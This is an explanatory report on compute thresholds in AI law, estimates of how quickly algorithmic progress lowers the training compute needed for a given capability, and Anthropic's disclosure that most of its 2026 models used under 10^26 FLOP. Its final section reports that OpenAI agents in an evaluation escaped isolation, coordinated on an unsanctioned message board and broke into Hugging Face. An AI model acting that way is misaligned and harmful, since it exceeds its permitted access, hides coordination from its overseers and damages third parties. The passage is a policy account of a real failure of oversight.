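# How falling compute requirements could undermine AI compute thresholds during a fast takeoff

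## What is a compute threshold, and why govern AI through large clusters?

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation above which the developer of an AI model takes on a legal duty, must file a report or faces a ban. "Compute" means the calculation used to train or run a model, and by extension the chips that perform it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all put such thresholds into law. The reasoning is that the most capable models come from enormous training runs, which only large clusters of specialised chips can carry out, and that such clusters are expensive and hard to hide. Algorithmic progress weakens this approach because developers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less calculation. The compute requirement (the training compute needed to reach a given capability with the best methods available at the time) therefore keeps falling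 while the legal threshold stays fixed.

### Training, inference and FLOP

To train a model, a developer runs a large body of data through it and adjusts its parameters, often many billions of numbers, until its predictions improve. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into a long first stage called pretraining. This is followed by fine-tuning on narrower data and by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request. A single request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use far more compute for inference than its developer used for training, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI.

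Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A training run is measured in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Most compute thresholds limit the total. The same article likens this total to the distance a car has travelled, and chip speed is then the reading on the speedometer.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a simple conversion. An Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second, so one A100 working flat out for a week gets through about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so a realistic estimate needs one more term, utilisation, the share of peak speed that the cluster achieves:

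training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The H100, the A100's successor, has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s delivers 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the rental price that Heim and Koessler use, the run costs about $125 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 chips the same 29 days and costs about $12.5 million. Heim and Koessler estimate $70 million and $7 million, which implies chips running at around 70% of that peak, and they call their rental price "rather optimistic". Neither estimate covers salaries or the experiments that precede the final run.

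There is less agreement on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and that downstream developers do it repeatedly. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a broader count. A recital of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and the New York and Illinois laws include reinforcement learning. The broader count looks better now than it did in 2024, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise capability by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and a count limited to pretraining would miss these gains.

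### Why compute attracts regulators

Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one person's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on this difference and names four properties of compute. Compute is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a government or a cloud company can keep someone away from a chip far more easily than from an algorithm. It is quantifiable by anyone with access to the records. Its supply chain is extremely concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

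Heim and Koessler also note that developers can estimate training compute before training starts. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run first works out the size of the run for its own budget. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, before there is a finished model to test. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

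Large AI training runs may be detectable, but regulators have so far made little use of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud companies already log chip-hours, networking and power draw for billing, and that software trained on such signals has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But the users in that test were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a customer who disguises the workload. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. The paper also finds that the EU's rules, the former US rules and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

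### A first filter

Heim and Koessler make a more modest case for thresholds than critics sometimes suppose, calling compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Training compute correlates with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Loss correlates with capability, and capability with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. Capabilities can jump while loss improves smoothly, and larger models have at times done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well a society can absorb an attack.

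They conclude that a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to notify the regulator and investigate what the model can do. Capability tests and a risk assessment would then determine which safeguards the model needs. Compute alone could trigger a few precautions, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold in a similar way. It requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, even though that number doesn't mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

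Capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms, both track danger more closely than a raw FLOP count does, but they take more work and are harder to verify. Capability tests also can't be run until there is a model to test.

Heim and Koessler argue that developers have little to gain from evading a threshold by cutting compute, because with a fixed training method, less compute produces a weaker model. Falling compute requirements weaken this argument, since a better method lets a developer go below the threshold without losing capability. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and class it as natural progress, not circumvention. That fairly describes the developer's motives, but the regulator misses the same model either way.

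### The thresholds as of December 2026

| Instrument | Compute threshold | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; more for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
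| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | As in California, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations, counted as in New York | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Federal SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | No figure reported | Evaluations, with government power to block dangerous models | Proposed |

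Heim and Koessler cite Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act for the EU threshold, and Articles 52 and 55 for the duties attached to it. The threshold creates a presumption about a model, and the Act allows the threshold to be changed later.

New York and Illinois define a frontier model in nearly the same words. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, it is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same threshold and counts operations the same way. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) confirms the figure for the version that the governor signed in July and reports that California uses it too. It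 also says New York has a second test, compute costs above $100 million, but that test does not appear in the amended text.

Two features of the state laws matter when compute requirements fall. First, the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A young company with less revenue would have much lighter duties, even if it trained a very capable model using more than 10^26 operations. Second, the duties fall on whoever trains the model. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the New York amendments, says that companies that only use, host, license or build on other developers' models fall outside the definition of a developer.

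There is currently no federal compute threshold of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order also required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. By the conversion above, that is about 100,000 H100s, enough to cross the 10^26 training threshold in a month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three bills now before Congress and mentions no compute figure for any of them. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, scaled its duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

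### Trigger, cap and chokepoint

Every enacted threshold in the table is a trigger. A developer that crosses it must report, test or publish, but may still train the model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three state laws, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. When a model that should be covered stays below the threshold, regulators lose information, which is serious but often recoverable.

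A cap forbids training beyond a set amount of compute, or limits how much compute a developer may use for some kind of work. If a cap misses a model, someone has already built what the rule was meant to prevent. So far, caps are mostly proposals. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting the networking between chips so that nobody can join enough of them into a large training cluster. Ansari reviews a proposal for tamper-proof counters in chips that would halt work after a fixed number of FLOP, and judges that such metering still needs research and development. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious input to bound. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a California bill would limit the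 share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs may devote to AI that improves itself.

A chokepoint restricts access to the hardware itself. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The chip limits are based on performance, so applying them doesn't require knowing what a buyer intends to train. Ansari notes that the controls provide no way to check where chips end up after sale, or to stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent machines through the cloud.

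Triggers, caps and chokepoints all work only if dangerous models require a large, visible cluster and models below the line are not dangerous. For a chokepoint, the line is the amount of compute an actor can still get despite the controls.

The conditions can fail separately, and the remedies differ. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, a developer would then need 10,000 H100s for a month. The American state laws would no longer cover the model, but the cluster would still be a large industrial site, and a legislature could respond by lowering the threshold. If the requirement instead fell a thousandfold, to 10^23 FLOP, a hundred chips could train the model in a month for about $125,000. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great many harmless projects, and the authorities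 would have trouble finding the dangerous one.

Both conditions were meant to hold only for general-purpose models at the frontier. Sastry and colleagues limit their case for compute governance to these models. They warn that specialised models, such as those for military use, can be dangerous even with little compute, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance to protect privacy. Even at the frontier, it is unclear whether leading models have already fallen below the legal thresholds.

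### Takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise far faster than before, mainly because AI does the research. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, uses the related term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that fully automates AI research and development, with an intelligence explosion as a possible result. An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms alone, with a roughly fixed stock of chips, is a software intelligence explosion. This version is the biggest problem for compute thresholds, because better algorithms lower the compute requirement. Heim and Koessler expect the link between training compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would leave regulators time to adjust. In a fast takeoff the link might weaken in weeks, but the New York law requires a large developer to review its safety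 framework only once a year.

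## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The compute requirement falls several-fold a year even without a takeoff. Published estimates of the yearly factor range from under 2 to about 60, and a threshold could stay useful for years or only for months depending on which one applies. Much of the spread comes from researchers measuring different things. The highest figures measure how little compute other developers need to catch up with a model that took a lot of compute to train, and the lowest are for very small training runs.

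### How researchers measure it

Researchers measure this fall by comparing the compute needed to reach the same performance at different dates. A new method that needs a tenth as much compute to reach that performance has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

Suppose the requirement falls by the same factor g every year. A capability that needs C FLOP today will need C / g^t after t years, so the time for the requirement to fall by a factor F is

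t = ln F / ln g years

If a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, the threshold in the American state laws, and the compute needed falls 3× a year, an equally capable model will take 10^25 FLOP after ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years. At 10× a year, the same tenfold fall takes one year, and at 60× about seven months. A thousandfold fall, to the 10^23 FLOP that a hundred H100s can supply in a month, takes 6.3 years at 3×, three years at 10× and 20 months at 60×.

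There are two main ways to find g. One is to track the smallest training run among models that reach a certain score. This uses only real training runs, but there are few such models, and there is nothing to compare until a second developer reaches the score. The other is to fit a scaling curve, which shows how performance improves with compute under a fixed method. Extending the curve for an older method gives the compute that method would have needed to match a newer model. Usually nobody has done that larger run, so the answer depends on the curve holding at untested scales.

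### The estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, mostly by retraining published models. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved every 16 months, or fell by about 1.7× a year. The figure is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and counting only those 62 would cut the gain from 44× to 30×. The requirement fell faster in machine translation, by 61× in three years.

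For language models, the standard figure is about 3× a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected more than 200 test results for models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a known scaling law, in which loss depends on a model's number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

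They then let each parameter and each unit of text count for more each year, and fitted the rate of increase. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth in effective N and effective D together gives the fall in the compute requirement. In the best fit, the requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× reduction per year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×.

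Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this trend implies a total gain of 22,000×, but the paper notes that the data do not directly show a gain of even 10,000×. It also warns that the results are not compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones by using every modern technique.

Loss is a narrow measure of what a model can do, and later studies have turned to benchmarks, the standardised tests on which developers compare models. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 of them into a single capability scale covering 179 models. They then assumed that

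capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute under a fixed method, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With the central values of Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, it falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

The weak point is k, which the study estimated from 12 models in three of Meta's Llama families. The Llama 2 family gives a fall of 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×, with a full range of uncertainty from 1× to 50×. Extra compute added relatively little capability in the Llama 3.1 family, so better methods account for more of the observed progress in that calculation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also used Llama 3.1, together with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, but measured capability by the length of the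 tasks a model can complete, and estimated a fall of only 3.5× a year.

The 60× figure comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher took models released between 2023 and 2025, sorted them by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line to the smallest training runs that reached each score. The lines implied that the compute needed fell by between 2× and about 30,000× a year, and each used at most eight models. Their average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, is 57× a year, and their median is 16×. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, a third of the figure in the title, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

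One pair of models makes the faster rates more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it despite using about a tenth of the training compute. However, the newer model costs more to run because it writes out far more reasoning before answering.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, reviews these and other studies and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The guess is meant to cover all training, including the stages after pretraining. Ho is also the first author of the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* study, so the three do not independently confirm one another.

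| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers that match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 4.3 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of language models | 2012–2023 | About 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | To 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) | 1.3 years |
| Scher | Smallest run to reach a benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) | 10 or 7 months |
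| Epoch AI | Judgement based on the literature | 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1 year |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the gap comes from what each study counts as a better method. The 2024 study covers only pretraining. Scher's also covers what developers did to a model afterwards, as well as distillation, which means training a smaller or weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

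Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. Scher kept them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. Scher's choice is more useful to a regulator who wants to know when a second company could match an existing model with a smaller cluster. But distillation saves compute only after somebody has trained the larger model, so including it helps little in estimating how soon a capability could first appear with little compute.

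Estimates of the rate can also mistake differences between companies for progress over time, because the first model to reach a score has sometimes used compute inefficiently. xAI's Grok 3 set a record in February 2025, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same capability band with much less compute, by Scher's figures. That tenfold gap reflects differences between the two companies rather than a week of progress in training methods. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that gap as a month of progress would imply that the requirement falls by an implausible factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year.

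A critic who raised this problem in the comments on Scher's post suspected that a few such models accounted for the whole result. When Scher recalculated without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remained. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models can score higher without being as capable as their scores suggest. Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to inference. The critic still agreed that 3× was too low for catching up. For one particular score, Scher forecast a 20× fall in required compute over the following year, and the critic forecast about 13×.

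The lower estimates have problems too. The 2024 study assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. If the labs with the most compute also had the best methods, a statistical fit can't easily separate the effects of compute and methods. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this could have inflated the growth rate by as much as nine times. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the confidence interval for the study's 3× estimate runs from 1.5× to 64×.

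For a threshold near the frontier, 10× a year is a reasonable planning figure, and anything from 3× to 20× would be unsurprising. The 60× rate depends on a weighting that its author discounts. At 10×, a legislature would have to divide its threshold by ten every year to keep covering the same capability.

### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the improvements that mattered most.

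They began by removing modern improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute each, and their gains overlapped. Going from an LSTM, the type of network that language models used before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer gave a combined gain of 7.9×, whereas multiplying the individual gains together would have predicted 21.7×. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, they got less than 100×, far below the 2024 study's 22,000×.

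They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose that loss, measured above the lowest level any model could reach, falls as a × C^(−p) for the older method and b × C^(−q) for the newer one, with q larger than p. An older run with compute C then matches a newer run with a smaller amount C′, and the gain is

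C / C′ = (a / b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows as runs get bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts the compute needed by 2× at 10^15 FLOP and by 1,000× at 10^25 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about the size of a notable training run in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, the Transformer improved compute efficiency by 352×. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction that led developers to train smaller models on more text for the same compute, contributed another 3.7×, and everything else together contributed 2.6×. The total estimated gain since 2012 is 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88%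 of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The historical rate can therefore show progress even when the compute needed for a fixed capability isn't falling. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the Transformer and developers had simply built bigger ones. Each new model would have been further ahead of what an LSTM could have done with the same compute, so a study that used the LSTM as its baseline would have recorded progress every year. But the compute needed for any fixed capability would have fallen only once, when the Transformer arrived. Byrnes (2026) makes this argument against the 3× figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Apart from the Transformer and getting its settings right, Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps 10×, or about 30% a year. Byrnes calls this a quick estimate by a non-expert, but it is close to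 what the experiments show.

The 3× yearly fall in the 2024 study is partly a by-product of growing clusters, so a regulator can't assume that the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will keep falling at that rate. Direct comparisons such as Scher's don't have this particular flaw, because they compare real models at the same level of capability. But they show even faster falls, which suggests that data, distillation and post-training caused much of the recent fall.

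### What scale dependence implies for small hardware

If the largest gains appear only in large runs, developers with little compute have gained much less from a decade of research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20× for 10^16 FLOP training runs. Chips improved by about 32× over a similar period, by the usual Moore's law estimate, so better hardware did more than better algorithms at that scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) later interpolated a figure for 10^18 FLOP. The last column below again assumes an H100 running at 40% of its peak.

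| Size of training run | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | About 20× | 1.3× | 25 seconds |
| 10^18 FLOP | 155× | 1.6× | 42 minutes |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360× | 2.1× | About a year |

The last column matters for governance because a "small" run in these experiments is much smaller than what a regulator would call small. A run of 10^16 FLOP takes one modern chip less than half a minute, while a month-long run on a hundred H100s uses more compute than the biggest run in the table. The slow progress at 10^16 FLOP is therefore good evidence that nobody will train a frontier model on a laptop over a weekend, but much weaker evidence about what a company could do with a hundred chips.

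Scale dependence gives large clusters a lasting advantage. If the next major invention resembles the Transformer, the developers with the biggest training runs will benefit most and widen their lead over everyone else. Scale dependence also makes such inventions hard to spot without a large cluster, which is one objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion.

Other small-scale experiments give similar results. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes tests on a scaled-down version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Three improvements that help at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5×, while published results put the gain from improvements that need scale at 10× to 50× or more. Josephson adds that the improvements that help at any size still make thresholds harder to set, since developers can keep making those gains without a large cluster.

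Gundlach also looked at a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The rules fix the training data and limit model size. Gundlach considers the results consistent with a gain of about 1.6× a year since 2019, almost exactly the rate in the second row of the table. Running the hardware more efficiently contributed only about 1.1×. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, so counting FLOP captures most of the improvement, at least for this kind of model.

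The large-scale numbers are less certain. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 352× figure depends on extending their curves across several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs than Transformers, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The conclusion that large runs gained much more than small ones still looks sound.

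### Better data or better models?

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers kept the training data fixed, but developers also changed their data over time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of these designs and datasets, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute requirement by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design.

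The gains from better designs and better data were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of 44× in six years, or about 1.9× a year. Better designs alone would have given only 1.2× a year. The 2019 data consisted of about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 data comes from scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a separate model trained to pick out the text most likely to improve performance.

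The 2019 baseline was already a Transformer, so the comparison excludes the largest single improvement in model design. This helps reconcile the result with the LSTM experiments. Patel and Han also argue that compute efficiency is the wrong way to judge much of the work on models, because its main achievement was to enable very large training runs that would otherwise have become unstable or run out of memory.

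Gundlach is sceptical that the text itself improved so much. GPT-2's developers probably trained on a small dataset many times over, and they would have done better by training once on more text. Gundlach estimates that higher-quality text, with the amount held fixed, gave a gain of around 2× to 4× over the period, and suspects that some newer datasets do well because they resemble the benchmarks. This distinction matters less to a regulator, because the compute requirement falls whether developers found better text or learned to use it better.

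Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's open project nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, in three hours on eight H100s. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold fall in cost: 8× from better data, 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from software tuned to the chips. These are guesses, though Patel and Han also think data contributed more than algorithms.

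For small developers, this partly offsets the bad news about scale. A run of 10^19 FLOP takes a single H100 about seven hours, and at that size better data cut the compute needed by a factor of twelve. The datasets in the experiment are public. Small models may benefit most from better data. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a very large one can handle almost any text and may do worse if heavy filtering means it trains repeatedly on the same material. Nobody has run the same experiment at 10^25 FLOP, so the 12-to-3.7 split may not hold for the models that thresholds cover.

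### What the measurements leave out

Every direct measurement starts when somebody first demonstrates a capability. Hernandez and Brown point out that this misses any reduction in compute that made the capability possible. They suggest that an earlier game-playing method, simply scaled up, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute to reach the level of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Nobody tried that, so the reduction doesn't appear in any trend. This omission is serious for a compute threshold, because a new method could produce a dangerous capability below the threshold on its first appearance. The usual picture is that a capability first appears in a very large run, and the compute it needs then falls towards the threshold over months or years.

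The larger omission is reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. The best-controlled studies of efficiency, including the LSTM experiments and Patel and Han's, cover only pretraining. Epoch AI finds that no existing estimate fully captures the later stages, because companies publish too little about how much compute they use for them.

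The limited evidence suggests large gains. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models did as well on difficult science and mathematics questions as conventional models with roughly ten times the training compute. The main yearly estimate for these later stages is an informal 3× from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. The gains also seem to depend on scale, since better reinforcement-learning algorithms have changed the slope of training curves as well as their height.

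The missing data can also make the compute requirement appear to fall when it hasn't. The training figures in Scher's study mostly leave out compute used after pretraining. Scher thinks this is less than 10% of pretraining compute for the great majority of the models, but not for Grok 4, which used a lot. If a developer halves its pretraining compute and uses the saved compute for reinforcement learning, a study that counts only pretraining will show a twofold gain in efficiency, although total compute has not changed.

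Where the law counts compute used for reinforcement learning, as in New York and Illinois, the legal total for a given capability can fall more slowly than the total researchers have measured. It could also fall faster, because large-scale reinforcement learning is only a few years old and developers may still find easy savings in it.

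## Have leading models already slipped below the legal thresholds?

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many with considerably less. McCandlish said these include models that "pushed the frontier of capabilities". So some leading models are already below the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the strongest may still be above it.

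Labs usually keep these figures from their competitors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, McCandlish accepted that publishing them had a competitive downside but thought the issue was too important to keep them secret. The disclosure also makes Anthropic look good, since it implies that the company trains more efficiently than outsiders had assumed.

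### What the disclosure covers

McCandlish gave no total for any single model and didn't explain how Anthropic counts compute. McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread (backslashN, 2026). The state laws count those stages too, so the totals aren't low simply because Anthropic left out everything after pretraining.

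The statement covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a longer Chinese report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the November model scores 186.3, while Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scores 179.4. McCandlish's figures do not show how much compute the unreleased models took.

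Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the backslashN thread who estimates the size of training runs, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov's candidates for the models below the threshold are Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0. These are guesses, and Nesov had to revise an earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models because of the disclosure.

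Part of that error probably came from the number format. Outsiders estimate a training total from the number of chips and the length of the run, but a chip such as the H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. The laws count an operation in either format as one operation, so guessing the wrong format makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about two. Nesov had assumed 8-bit training and now leans towards 16-bit, on about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute instead of 50,000. At 16 bits and 40% of peak speed, 25,000 H100s take 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

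Anthropic's next frontier model may be well above the threshold again. Nesov guesses that its pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the run by at least six weeks.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless expects the threshold to become less informative. Kaplan's essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes the company's record of pretraining loss. According to 机器之心's report on the essay, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning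 all need a great deal of it.

California's SB 53 covers Anthropic even though most of its models are below the threshold. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so one training run above 10^26 operations is enough to cover the company. But some duties depend on the individual model. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new frontier model, and must report an incident only if it involves a frontier model. A lab that followed Kaplan's forecast from the start and never went above 10^26 would have no duties under the law.

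The disclosure also worried people who want an international agreement to slow AI. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal to make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the proposal assumed, a covert project is easier. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's better methods cut the requirement threefold, an equally capable model would still take 10^26 FLOP, or a month on 100,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide.

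### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. California's AI safety law, SB 53, was already in force, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold.

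According to IT之家, McCandlish's post cites the break-in as a case that escaped regulation because the law relied only on the 10^26 compute figure. McCandlish also says that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so the claim about an OpenAI model must be based on what OpenAI or the state has disclosed.

The definition of an incident was probably an obstacle too. Under SB 53 as the governor signed it in 2025, a developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

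- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
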